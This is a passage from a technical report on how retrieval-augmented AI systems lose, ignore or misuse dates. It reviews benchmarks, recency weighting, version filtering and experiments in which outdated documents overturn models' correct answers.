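Some differences in the table have causes other than dates. The system with marked passages also retrieved more passages than the standard RAG system, and GraphRAG used a weaker model to write its answers. But the individual errors fit the explanation that condensing removes dates. When asked when a woman had painted a sunrise, GraphRAG answered only that she had mentioned making a painting "last year", a phrase that becomes wrong when read in a later year. The extracted facts still included the date, 8 May 2022.

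A better extraction model may not prevent this loss. When An replaced the extraction model with a stronger one, accuracy over all question types rose only from 29.7% to 30.3% on a subset of 185 questions. Any date the model leaves out during extraction can't be recovered from what remains. Facts planted in a form that suited the extractor survived well, so the loss isn't inevitable. These tests used conversations and mostly 2024 models, and the percentages may differ for registers and reports.

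Finally, a system can have the date and not pass it on. *NuggetIndex* criticizes graph-based retrieval systems, including an industrial one from Amazon, for treating what they retrieve as unchanging and not telling the answering model when it applied. The planner's assistant would then receive the word "warehouse" without the page's 2026 date.

### A minimal record

A small record attached to each piece of evidence would prevent most of these losses. *Chronofy* (2026), a design for time-aware retrieval, attaches an observation time, a reliability weight between 0 and 1, and details such as the source and whether it is text or an image. A single time isn't enough for the register entry, which has a filing date and a tenancy period, or for the playground photograph if the city took it in 2024 and published it in 2026. The version below records these times separately.

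| Field | Register entry | Playground photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The listing, in its original words | The image |
| Original source | City business register | City photographer |
| True from, true until | Unknown, unknown | At least the day of capture |
| Recorded or published | 2016 | 2026 |
| Captured, earliest and latest | Does not apply | 1 January to 31 December 2024 |
| Basis for the dates | Stamp in the register | Year in the photographer's caption |
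| Route | Directory 2025, property website 2026 | City website 2026 |
| Last confirmed | 2016 | 2024 |
| Replaced by | Nothing found, December 2026 | Nothing found, December 2026 |

The content stays in its original words because a paraphrase may drop a date not yet entered in a field. The valid time can be recorded as "unknown". If a program copied 2016 into "true from", it would invent a start date for the tenancy, and a blank end date could mean either that there is no end or that nobody looked for one. The capture date needs a start and an end so that it can hold a composite's date range or an estimate based on the picture's content.

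Recording the basis for a date lets a reader trust a date stamped in a register more than one a model guessed from a photograph's appearance. Recording the route the information took shows that the directory and the property website copied it from the register. For the open-ended row in the bitemporal table, "last confirmed" gives the latest date the entry was known to be true. "Replaced by" needs the date of the search for a successor, since one may appear the next day.

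Each program that handles a source should add its own step to the record and leave the earlier dates unchanged, much as Exif 3.0 requires for DateTimeOriginal. The record also has to reach the model as text next to the passage, for example: "Register entry filed in 2016, copied in 2025, tenancy dates unknown, no later entry found as of December 2026."

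## How well do models know and reason about time?

Even if every date in that record reaches the model, it has to put the dates in order, measure the time between them and see which periods overlap. It also helps if the model knows which facts about the world have changed, and when. In the planner's case, the model would use the first ability to work out that the register is eight years older than the photograph. With the second, it might know that the storage firm has left, even without a document.

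Tests easily confuse the two, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't have to work anything out.

### Working with dates

If a test lists Chelsea's head coaches and asks who came before Mauricio Pochettino, a model may answer from memory and ignore the dates. Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Test of Time*, removed this shortcut by replacing names with codes. With codes, the Chelsea list looks like this:

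| Coach | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| E4 | September 2022 | April 2023 |
| E3 | January 2021 | September 2022 |
| E2, first spell | July 2019 | January 2021 |
| E2, second spell | April 2023 | June 2023 |
| E1 | July 2018 | June 2019 |

The coach before E5 was E2, who came back for two months in 2023, but Gemini Advanced, Google's paid chatbot at the time, answered E4. When the list had the real names, the chatbot correctly answered Frank Lampard, so it probably relied on memory for that answer.

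The benchmark has two parts. The first has 2,800 questions about coded facts, such as who held a certain role in 1932. The second has 1,850 calculations. In one, a driving licence expires on 18 May 2017 and the holder can renew it up to 117 days early, so the earliest renewal date is 21 January.

Fatemi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models correctly answered 47% to 72% of questions about who held a role in a given year, the type closest to the planner's. They got 89% to 93% right when asked when a role started or ended, because they could copy that date from the list. The year question requires inferring that 1932 falls between, say, 1928 and 1935. The models did worst on durations, with at most 16% correct, although about a fifth to a quarter of the wrong answers from GPT-4 and Gemini were within a day of the right one.

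The order of the facts also mattered. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 46% of the coded questions correctly when the facts were in random order, and 74% when they were grouped by entity and then sorted by start date. GPT-4 gained only two points from the same sorting. A retrieval system can easily sort its passages this way, so it is probably worth doing even if the gain is small.

Models from 2025 are better at this. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) tested 13 of them on 600 puzzles. Each puzzle gives clues to a date, such as a historical event, the president in office or the day of the week, and the model has to find all the dates that fit (between one and six). A second version of each puzzle replaces clues such as historical events with the dates themselves, so the model doesn't have to recall anything.

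| Model | Correct when it must recall the dates | Correct when the puzzle gives the dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

Having to recall the dates therefore lowered GPT-5's score by about 29 points and the smaller GPT-5-nano's by 44. Web search improved the scores, but models nearly always did better still when the puzzle gave the dates, even though all the events were easy to find online. This is a good reason to put a source's dates beside it in the text rather than leave the model to look them up.

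GPT-5 is over a year old, and its successors probably score higher. The planner's assistant also has an easier calculation, subtracting 2016 from 2024, so it is unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong. But in these tests the dates a model needs are either in the question or easy to look up, and in *Test of Time* every role has a start and an end, whereas the register entry has only the year it was filed.

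It is also unclear how well a good score on one of these tests carries over to other material. Researchers usually divide reasoning about time into arithmetic with dates and understanding of relations such as "before" and "during". In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked whether this division holds by training six small open models on one test and trying them on another. Scores rose by 7 to 23 points on the test used for training, but changed by −3 to +1 points on a different test of supposedly the same skill.

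Abbood and colleagues also rated how much each question in nine datasets requires each of 18 abilities, and found that performance depended more on background knowledge than on numerical or logical reasoning. Larger models might transfer what they learn better, but until someone shows this, a developer whose system reads business registers should test it on business registers.

*TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 38,522 questions that draw partly on news and dialogue. Using real text brings a test closer to practice, but a model may have seen the same news in training, so it could again answer from memory instead of reasoning.

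### Knowing which facts have changed

Tests of models' knowledge of changing facts became common from 2021. That year, SituatedQA collected questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them, and TimeQA attached dates to questions about changing facts from Wikipedia. StreamingQA followed in 2022 with fourteen years of dated news. It compared models that answered from memory with models that could read the articles, according to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026). RealTime QA also began in 2022, asking new questions from the news every week, and in 2023 FreshQA mixed facts that never change with facts that change quickly. All these tests need updating because their answers go out of date.

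Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, tested 15 models on facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations, such as who led them at a given date. The facts come from Wikidata, an open database, and are current to the end of 2024. The test covers five abilities:

- recalling a fact for a given date or period
- coping with a passage from the wrong period
- refusing a question about an impossible date, such as who was US president in 1712
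- understanding indirect dates, such as "when George W. Bush held the position of U.S. president"
- putting events in order and calculating with dates

GPT-4o had the best average, 79.4 out of 100. It scored 95 on putting two events in order but 45 on questions such as who was president 2,130 days after 11 July 2007. To answer that, a model has to count forward to May 2013 and then recall that Barack Obama was in office.

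Recall also depended heavily on how much people write about a subject. The models' average scores were about 80 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for organisations. Few people have written about the tenants of one city building, so a model's memory probably won't help the planner.

GPT-4o refused at least 98% of the questions about impossible dates, while Llama 3 8B refused only 2% of those set in 2050. The year 2050 is an easy case because no model has data from then. A date a few months after the end of training is harder to judge.

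In *ChroKnowledge*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) sorted facts into those that changed during a period, those that could have changed but didn't, and those that can't change, such as mathematical truths. Between 2010 and 2019, for example, Donald Tusk changed jobs, while Stephen Breyer stayed on the US Supreme Court. Eleven models did worse on questions about recent years, and the decline was steeper for facts that had changed.

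The decline was clearest when models had to write the answer themselves. Performance held up better when they only had to pick an option or judge a statement true or false. Park and colleagues also tried asking about the neighbouring years first, step by step. This raised recall by 11.5% for biomedical facts and 2.8% for general ones, but it worked mainly for facts that had not changed, where an outdated answer does no harm.

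*When Facts Change* (2025) tested 12 models on updates to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and on World Health Organization outbreak reports. According to *Time Present and Time Past*, accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed, and models often wrote an outdated answer even though they chose the current one in a multiple-choice version. *EvoWiki* (2025), which sorts facts into stable, evolved and uncharted, also found that models often give outdated answers about evolved facts.

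A model can therefore have learned a new fact and still produce the old one, perhaps because the old one appears more often in its training data. Multiple-choice tests would then overstate how current a model's answers are, since users don't give an assistant options to choose from.

### When medical advice changed

The most detailed recent test, in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. Korean guidelines on obesity, for example, changed between 2018 and 2024 as new drugs became available. Language models extracted the differences between versions and turned them into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

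GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Models did worse when Guan and colleagues asked what an older guideline had recommended. Across models, accuracy on these historical questions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones. A doctor checking whether a 2015 treatment followed the rules of 2015 would need this kind of historical knowledge, as would the planner asking who occupied the building during the 2017 fire.

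Guan and colleagues then checked whether models knew when advice had changed. For each change, they showed a model the old and new recommendations and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether it agreed with each one according to the latest guideline at that time. A model that knew the history would agree with the old recommendation until the update and with the new one afterwards.

The published percentages imply 55 cases. GPT-5 got the pattern right in two and switched recommendations in the wrong year in three. In seven, it supported the newest recommendation for every year, including years before anyone had issued it. Its answers in the other 43 followed no pattern. The measure may be strict, since each case needs 54 yes-or-no answers and a few stray ones could spoil the pattern. But the three open models in the same test got no cases right.

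Search tools helped only partly. In a separate run, GPT-5 without tools correctly answered 80% of the current questions and 38% of the historical ones. With the ToolUniverse toolkit, it scored 85% and 52%. With another toolkit, Biomni, its score fell to 77% on current questions and rose to 44% on historical ones. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which Guan and colleagues attributed to conflicting material from a web search.

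Results in programming are similar. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested 13 models on software libraries whose commands change between versions. Giving the models the documentation improved their results, but telling them the version number did not. The version number, like the year in a question about guidelines, helps only if the model has learned which facts go with it.

### Why a stated cutoff misleads

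A model's stated cutoff marks only the end of its newest training data, so an assistant cannot assume that its knowledge is complete up to that date. Cheng and colleagues give the example of somebody who asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice, without realising that the model knows the tax code as it was in 2022.

One study collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and tested which version each model predicted best, word by word. Three families of models trained on a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia best predicted the March 2020 versions. The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy but best predicted versions from 2019.

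Part of the cause is that new collections of web pages contain old text. Cheng and colleagues also found that the software that removes duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly, so a model may see several old versions of a page for each new one. Leaving Wikipedia out does not solve the problem, because other sites copy its pages. One of the Falcon models was trained on data that excluded Wikipedia's own site, but it still best predicted versions of the pages from around January 2020.

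Newer models show even larger gaps. van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and estimated a cutoff of May 2019. They count this as an error of 55 months, which is fair if the aim is to find where the training data ends. But the estimate may correctly reflect that the model knows Wikipedia best as it was in 2019.

Accuracy can also decline gradually before a cutoff. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on medical guidelines fell steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, whereas Pęzik and colleagues found sudden drops for news. The questions may explain the difference, because Pęzik and colleagues chose events that nobody could have predicted, while a model can sometimes guess a new recommendation from the research that led to it. Their method, which was designed to find sudden changes,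 may also have contributed.

It doesn't help much to ask the model itself. Pęzik and colleagues compared the developer's stated cutoff with the model's own answer and with the last drop in its scores:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Last drop in scores | Refusals after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 95% |
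| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | January 2025 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Only GPT-4o's three dates agree. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a date nearly three years earlier than OpenAI did. It also kept answering most questions about events after the date when its scores dropped, averaging 0.19 out of 2. This is worse for users than Claude Sonnet 4's refusals, which at least prompt a search.

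### Whether a model knows today's date

A model's idea of the current year is no more reliable, because it depends on the example conversations its developers happen to use in the final stage of training. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those conversations, a small model gave the current year as 2223. When they removed every conversation that contained a year, it answered 2021.

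The usual remedy is to put today's date in the instructions the model receives with each conversation. A small model trained to expect such an instruction repeated the stated year in 94.6% of 351 trials, with years from 1900 to 2250, but its choice of tense hardly changed. A model completing a sentence that begins "In 2030 there" should write "were" if the current year is 2041 and "will be" if it is 2026. The year at which the small model switched from past to future tense matched the stated year in only 1.7% of the trials.

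Results varied among the larger models. Qwen3.5-27B and the 9-billion-parameter version both repeated the stated year every time, but the 27B model matched its grammar to that year in 53% of trials and the 9B model in only 1%. None of the others reached 40%.

These results call for caution because most of the years were far from any that an assistant would meet in practice, none of the models was a leading commercial system, and choosing a tense is a different task from judging whether a source is too old. But they show that a model can state the date correctly and still write as if it were another year. It seems safer to calculate a source's age with ordinary software and give the model the result, such as "filed ten years ago", than to give it two dates and rely on it to compare them.

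### What these tests leave out

Nearly all of these tests score only whether the answer is correct. In *EvolveBench*, a model that receives a passage from the wrong period gets full marks for naming the right president, whether or not it mentions that the passage doesn't fit the date. Adding a warning might even lose it the point, because the answer has to match the key exactly. Models can't add a warning to a multiple-choice answer, and Pęzik and colleagues ruled warnings out by telling models to give only the answer, without comments.

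The planner needs a likely answer along with the reason to doubt the register, but a model can do well on these tests without ever giving that kind of answer. The closest thing the tests measure is how often a model declines to answer. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 37% of the guideline questions, and GPT-4.1 never did. A high rate of refusals may be a sign of caution, but it wouldn't help the planner.

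The tests also use only text, and most cover one fact at a time. None pairs a dated photograph with an older register entry, so they don't measure whether a model would notice the eight years between the two.

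## Can retrieval pick the version that still applies?

Before a model can compare a register entry with a photograph, a search component has to fetch both. The model usually sees only a few passages, so if the search returns an outdated one and misses its replacement, even perfect reasoning about dates won't help.

### Why similarity ignores time

As in the example of the policy that changed from "30 days" to "60 days", an embedding search barely distinguishes two versions of a text. It usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the closest possible match and near 0 for unrelated texts. Suppose the planner asks what a lorry permit costs. A two-year-old version of the city's fee page lists €40, and last month's version lists €60. The search might return the results below, with invented but realistic scores.

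| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Fee page, two years old (€40) | 0.82 |
| Fee page, 30 days old (€60) | 0.80 |
| Page on parking fines | 0.45 |

The search correctly puts parking fines last, but it ranks the outdated fee first. The gap of 0.02 comes from an incidental difference in wording, such as a sentence the city rephrased when it changed the price.

Adding the year to the text doesn't help much. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models capture numbers in text. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, and on four-digit integers they did no better than guessing. Years are four-digit integers, so these models probably embed "2024" and "2026" in much the same way. According to *TEMPS* (2026), this happens because nobody trained the underlying encoders to make distinctions about time.

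Better training would not remove every obstacle. Chen, Chen and Chen (2026) proved in *DeFuzzRAG* that no rule based only on symmetric similarity scores can always tell which of two dates came first. The similarity of 2016 to 2024 equals the similarity of 2024 to 2016, so the score can show how far apart two dates are but not their order. The proof doesn't apply to most remedies, which use a program to compare dates stored in a separate field.

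### A weight that halves with age

The usual remedy adds a bonus for recent passages. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, used this formula:

`score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age ÷ h)`

The recency bonus halves with each half-life h, so a passage of age h gets half the bonus and one of age 2h gets a quarter. The weight α sets how much similarity counts, and Grofsky's default is 0.7.

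The next table applies the formula to the two fee pages, with half-lives of one year and 30 years. It also covers a second question, about a 1990 law that is still in force. For that question, the search has found the law itself and a recent news article that mentions it in passing.

| Passage | Age | Similarity | Score, h = 1 year | Score, h = 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fee page | 2 years | 0.82 | 0.649 | 0.860 |
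| Current fee page | 30 days | 0.80 | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| Law of 1990, in force | 36 years | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.761 |
| News article on the law | 30 days | 0.60 | 0.703 | 0.719 |

With a half-life of one year, the current fee ranks first by a wide margin, but the news article ranks above the law. With a half-life of 30 years, the law ranks first, but the outdated fee returns to the top by 0.001. A single value of h for the whole collection therefore can't work for both questions. The half-life would have to depend on how often the fact changes, and the system would need information that prices change often and that this law has not changed.

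The default α also weights age heavily. A brand-new passage can outrank a very old one even if its similarity score is up to about 0.43 lower (0.3 ÷ 0.7).

Grofsky's experiments show that the method is sensitive to its settings. Similarity alone never placed the newest relevant item in the top ten results on any of three collections. Adding the recency bonus with a half-life of 14 days always did so on simulated security logs, but the same settings never did on 849,579 real logon records. Success there required a half-life of three days and an α of 0.3.

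The most realistic test used 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities. The newest relevant description reached the top ten for two of five questions at the default settings and for three at the best settings. The share of on-topic results in the top ten fell from 84% without the recency bonus to 68% at the best settings, though five questions are too few for precise percentages. In one failure, the newest description of a "privilege escalation" flaw ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and the recency bonus raised it only to 104th. Many systems fetch the 50 most similar passages and then reorder them by date, which would have missed the newest relevant description for four of the five questions.

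### What outdated documents did in HoH

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured the damage on a much larger scale. Their benchmark compares monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024. A program finds the sentences that changed between two versions of an article, and a small model trained on 2,000 hand-checked pairs discards edits that change only the wording. A larger model then turns each remaining change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, and its mock search engine contains both old and new versions.

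Without a weight for age, the engine's top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. A weight that favoured recent documents cut the outdated share to 50%, but it also cut the current share to 70%. Newer documents about something else probably displaced some correct ones, as the news article displaced the law.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested how an outdated passage affects a model's answers. Every model received one current passage and six others. In one version of the test all six were irrelevant, and in another, one of the six was outdated. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1.

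| Model | Score with six irrelevant passages | Score with five irrelevant and one outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 |

A single outdated passage lowered the models' scores by 24 to 37 points, even though the models received today's date, each document's last-modified date and an instruction to prefer the most current information. When the search found only outdated passages, the models usually gave confident wrong answers. They more often answered that they did not know when it found neither current nor outdated ones.

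The order of the passages mattered too. Llama 70B scored 75.1 with the newest passage first and 51.2 with the oldest first. Qwen 7B did better with the oldest first, scoring 44.0 compared with −2.8 with the newest first. A developer therefore needs to test the sorting order on the model in use.

HoH may overstate the problem for ordinary web search because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, its outdated documents are mostly earlier versions of the same article and so unusually similar to the current ones. In a collection of policies, laws or manuals, though, near-identical versions are normal. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may resist outdated passages better.

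### Filtering by date and by version

A filter removes passages from the wrong period instead of lowering their scores. *Re3* (2026), by Cao, Ouyang and colleagues, whose team shares members with HoH's, combines a time-aware encoder with a filter for obsolete versions.

Filters need dates, and many texts give only vague ones. Chen and colleagues rewrote the dates in 1,000 Wikipedia passages, changing "from 1990 to 1995" to "in the following years", for example. Three common search methods then found the right passage less often, and for one of them the share fell from 79% to 67%. Some of this drop may be due to wrong dates, since one rewrite turned June 1941 into "around the mid-1940s".

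DeFuzzRAG, the proposed remedy, works in three steps. A small language model first turns the time in the question into a range, so that "before 1975" becomes everything up to 1975. It then estimates a range for each retrieved passage, reading "a few years after the war" as 1946 to 1949 when the question is about the Second World War. Finally, a program drops every passage whose range does not overlap with the question's, and fetches more if too few remain. The method raised the share of questions with the right passage among the results by 15.7%.

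The overlap rule is lenient. In a worked example about the Cold War before 1975, the system kept a passage comparing Napoleonic alliances with the Cold War because the passage's estimated range ran from 1799 to 1991. The range also describes when events happened, not how long a statement stays true, so it would not show whether the €40 fee still applies.

To pick the version that still applies, a system needs to know which version replaced which. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a working system for official rules that stores this information in a separate field for each document. Its designers chose a strict rule instead of a ranking weight, which other ranking signals can override. They also didn't write "superseded by X" into the text of each passage, because a document usually enters the collection before anybody replaces it. If no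 admissible evidence remains, the system does not give an unsupported conclusion.

The link between versions matters most when the replacement uses different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a programming library, is still unpatched. The closest match is the announcement of the flaw, while the repair note, which says "fixed in version 4.17.12", ranked 420th of 2,300 documents. No reasonable half-life would fix this, but a link from the announcement to the note would. The "replaced by" field in the minimal record for the planner's sources provides this link.

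*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that stores the order of a document's versions, answered 90% of questions about document versions correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

Choosing the newest version would still be wrong for the planner's question about the 2017 fire. For law, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) proposes that a system should return the text in force on the date in question, or state that none was. Grofsky's version of this filter keeps only documents written by that date. It would keep the 2016 register entry but discard a 2018 fire report that named the tenant. A filter based on valid time, the period when a fact was true, would keep both if the system knew that period for each document.

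### When a newer date wins too easily

Many search systems use a language model to reorder the first results, and such models can favour recent text too much. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 questions. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage, without changing its text, and had the models rank the passages again. The dates were one year apart, from 1 January 1926 for the passage originally ranked first to 2025 for the one ranked last.

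The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved 95 places in the ranking. In a second test, four models chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. Llama 3 8B reversed 25% of its choices and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed 9%.

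These figures probably overstate the bias. The top ten started with the oldest possible dates, so even random reshuffling would have made it newer. The second test has the same weakness, because it counted every changed choice as a preference for the newer date. The bias also looks modest, since a model that ranked purely by date would have moved the top ten forward by 90 years. On the other hand, the passages in places 11 to 20 could have become older or newer, and they became newer for every model. Larger models were generally less affected. All seven models tested date from 2023 or 2024.

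A preference for newer dates rewards putting a new date on old content. Fang and colleagues note that most page updates are minor edits, such as fixing a typo, that still reset the date, and that traditional search engines often reward them. Stating that an older source is more reliable may not offset this, since *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that recency influences most models more than explicit reliability does when evidence conflicts.

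It is less clear how much redating a page helps it get cited by live services. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 143,249 answers to questions about US home internet from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between June and September 2026. Among pages of the same website, those one standard deviation older got 5.1% fewer citations, but one of the paper's five checks didn't support this result. The match between a page's best paragraph and the questions had an effect about three times as large. This suggests that a new date alone adds few citations, at least for these questions and the small models behind the services they tested.

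A retrieval system can also redate a page without the publisher's involvement. Crawlers often record the day they fetched a page, and a pipeline may pass that day to the model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two versions of the same Wikipedia page. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The 2024 version gave the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version gave the Boston Bruins. Each version carried its true revision date and a "collection date" of 16 or 17 July. Oh and colleagues then swapped only the collection dates.

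When the older version carried the date in the question, five open models lost 38 to 51 percentage points of accuracy on 595 pages. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, dropped from 77% to 28%. On 128 other pages, the models still lost 38 to 51 points when told not to choose by collection date. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most about two points on those 128 pages, so the problem may be confined to weaker models.

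The losses nearly vanished when both collection dates were months after the date in the question. The damaging case is common, though, because people mostly ask about today and systems often fetch pages on the same day. If a system knows a page's last revision date, it is safer to leave the fetch date out of the model's input.

### What a filter throws away

Filtering by date helps when the dates are accurate. Ahmed and colleagues found that an outdated document overturned fewer correct answers when the ranking considered how recent documents were and whether they had been replaced. The share of overturned answers fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but only with reliable dates. Oh and colleagues found a larger gain on questions about the earlier of two dates. Models that received only the version available by that date scored 15 to 31 points higher than models that received both versions.

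But a retriever that silently discards the older version also removes the evidence an assistant needs to report that the sources differ. An assistant that has seen only the new page will answer "€60" and cannot explain why the planner's printout gives €40. It also can't notice when the filter is wrong, for example because the "new" page is an old one that somebody reposted. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the latest version available by a given date can also discard later corrections.

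According to *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), MemStrata, a memory system, marks a contradicted value as invalid and excludes it from retrieval, whereas VersionRAG keeps every version so it can answer from a particular one. A system that keeps old versions can still return a record it has marked invalid as evidence, unless it checks the mark each time it reads the record.

The HoH results are a reason not to give the model the whole outdated passage. It might be safer to filter that passage out and have ordinary software add one line to the current page: "This page replaced a version from December 2024, which gave the fee as €40." The model would then have enough information to flag the change. It is unclear whether some models would still answer "€40".

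## Do models act on the dates in front of them?

Suppose the search works, and the planner's assistant receives the 2016 register entry with its date beside it. The date is useful only if it changes the answer. Ahmed and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether dates change models' answers, using official guidance that authorities later reversed.

### Outdated documents that overturn right answers

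The test has 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Each item has a question, a current answer, an outdated answer, and a one-line document supporting each answer. Each document usually gives a year and a recommendation.

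A quantity called P measures the damage that outdated documents do:

`P = right answers that become wrong after the outdated document ÷ questions answered correctly without any document`

In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53 medical questions correctly on its own. After reading the outdated document, it got 16 of them wrong, so P was 30%. P excludes questions that a model can't answer on its own, so it measures only the harm from the document.

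The wording around the document made a large difference. The table shows P for the medical questions.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document with its year | 30% | 37% |
| The same, labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Outdated document with its year, and an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| Both the label and the instruction | 66% | 76% |

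The first row is the better measure of the models' own judgement, because there they weren't told to follow the document over their own knowledge. The last two rows, where they were, are probably closer to what happens in practice, because developers of RAG systems often write such instructions to keep answers tied to their documents. The second row shows how much a false claim of freshness can matter, at least for Qwen. A property website makes that kind of claim when it reposts the 2016 register entry on a page dated 2026.

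The effect appeared in every subject and at every model size. With both the label and the instruction, P was as follows.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models were no better overall at resisting outdated documents, and in medicine they were worse. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without a document. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The samples outside medicine are too small to give reliable rates. The medical figure is close to those of the large open models that were told to follow the document, so GPT-5.5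 probably had the same instruction.

When six models received the up-to-date medical document instead of the expired one, none of their right answers became wrong, and they corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes. The models can use documents well, but they also tend to follow expired ones.

GPT-4o sorted the answers into current, outdated and unclear, and its labels matched human labels on 185 of 200. P counts unclear answers as wrong, so a model that reported both recommendations with their years might have been marked wrong. This probably affects few cases, because in the failures that Ahmed and colleagues break down, 65 of 71 answers gave the old recommendation.

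### The same document on two dates

P compares documents that recommend different things. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show exactly when the old advice stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document twice, changing only the evaluation date, and had it choose between the old and the new answer. For a guide to the *Chevron* doctrine, the two dates could be January 2024, when the doctrine still held, and January 2025, when it did not.

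A second quantity, G, measures how far the model's reliance on the document drops once it has expired:

`G = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired`

Suppose a model gives the old answer for 46 of 50 documents while they are valid and for 39 after they expire. G is then 0.92 − 0.78, or 0.14. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always or never follows the document scores 0.

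Each question came in three versions. The first gave only the dates, the second added a sentence stating when the document stopped applying, and the third put the same information in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
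| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. Once the prompt stated the validity boundary, they switched in 47 to 50 of them.

The first column doesn't quite show that models ignore dates. A model can't work out whether advice has changed just from seeing that a document is from 2015 and that today is 2025. It also needs to have learned about the reversal in training, and Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, too early to include a court ruling from 2024. A careful person with the same information would also have to guess on some questions. The test was also multiple-choice, so models had no way to warn that the old answer might be out of date.

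The small models failed to switch in most cases, even though they had both the evaluation date and the expiry date.

For anyone building such a system, the gap between the columns matters more than the low scores in the first column. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend that retrieval systems store effective dates, periods of validity and links to successors. That is realistic for laws and guidelines, but the planner's register entry has no known end date, so the assistant has only the kind of information in the first column.

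### What the evaluation date does inside a model

A language model represents each piece of its input as a long list of numbers, called its internal state at that position, and revises these lists layer by layer. Researchers can copy the list for one position from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. Ahmed and colleagues did this with the evaluation date in Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. For each model, they used up to 20 questions on which it had preferred the right answer at both dates.

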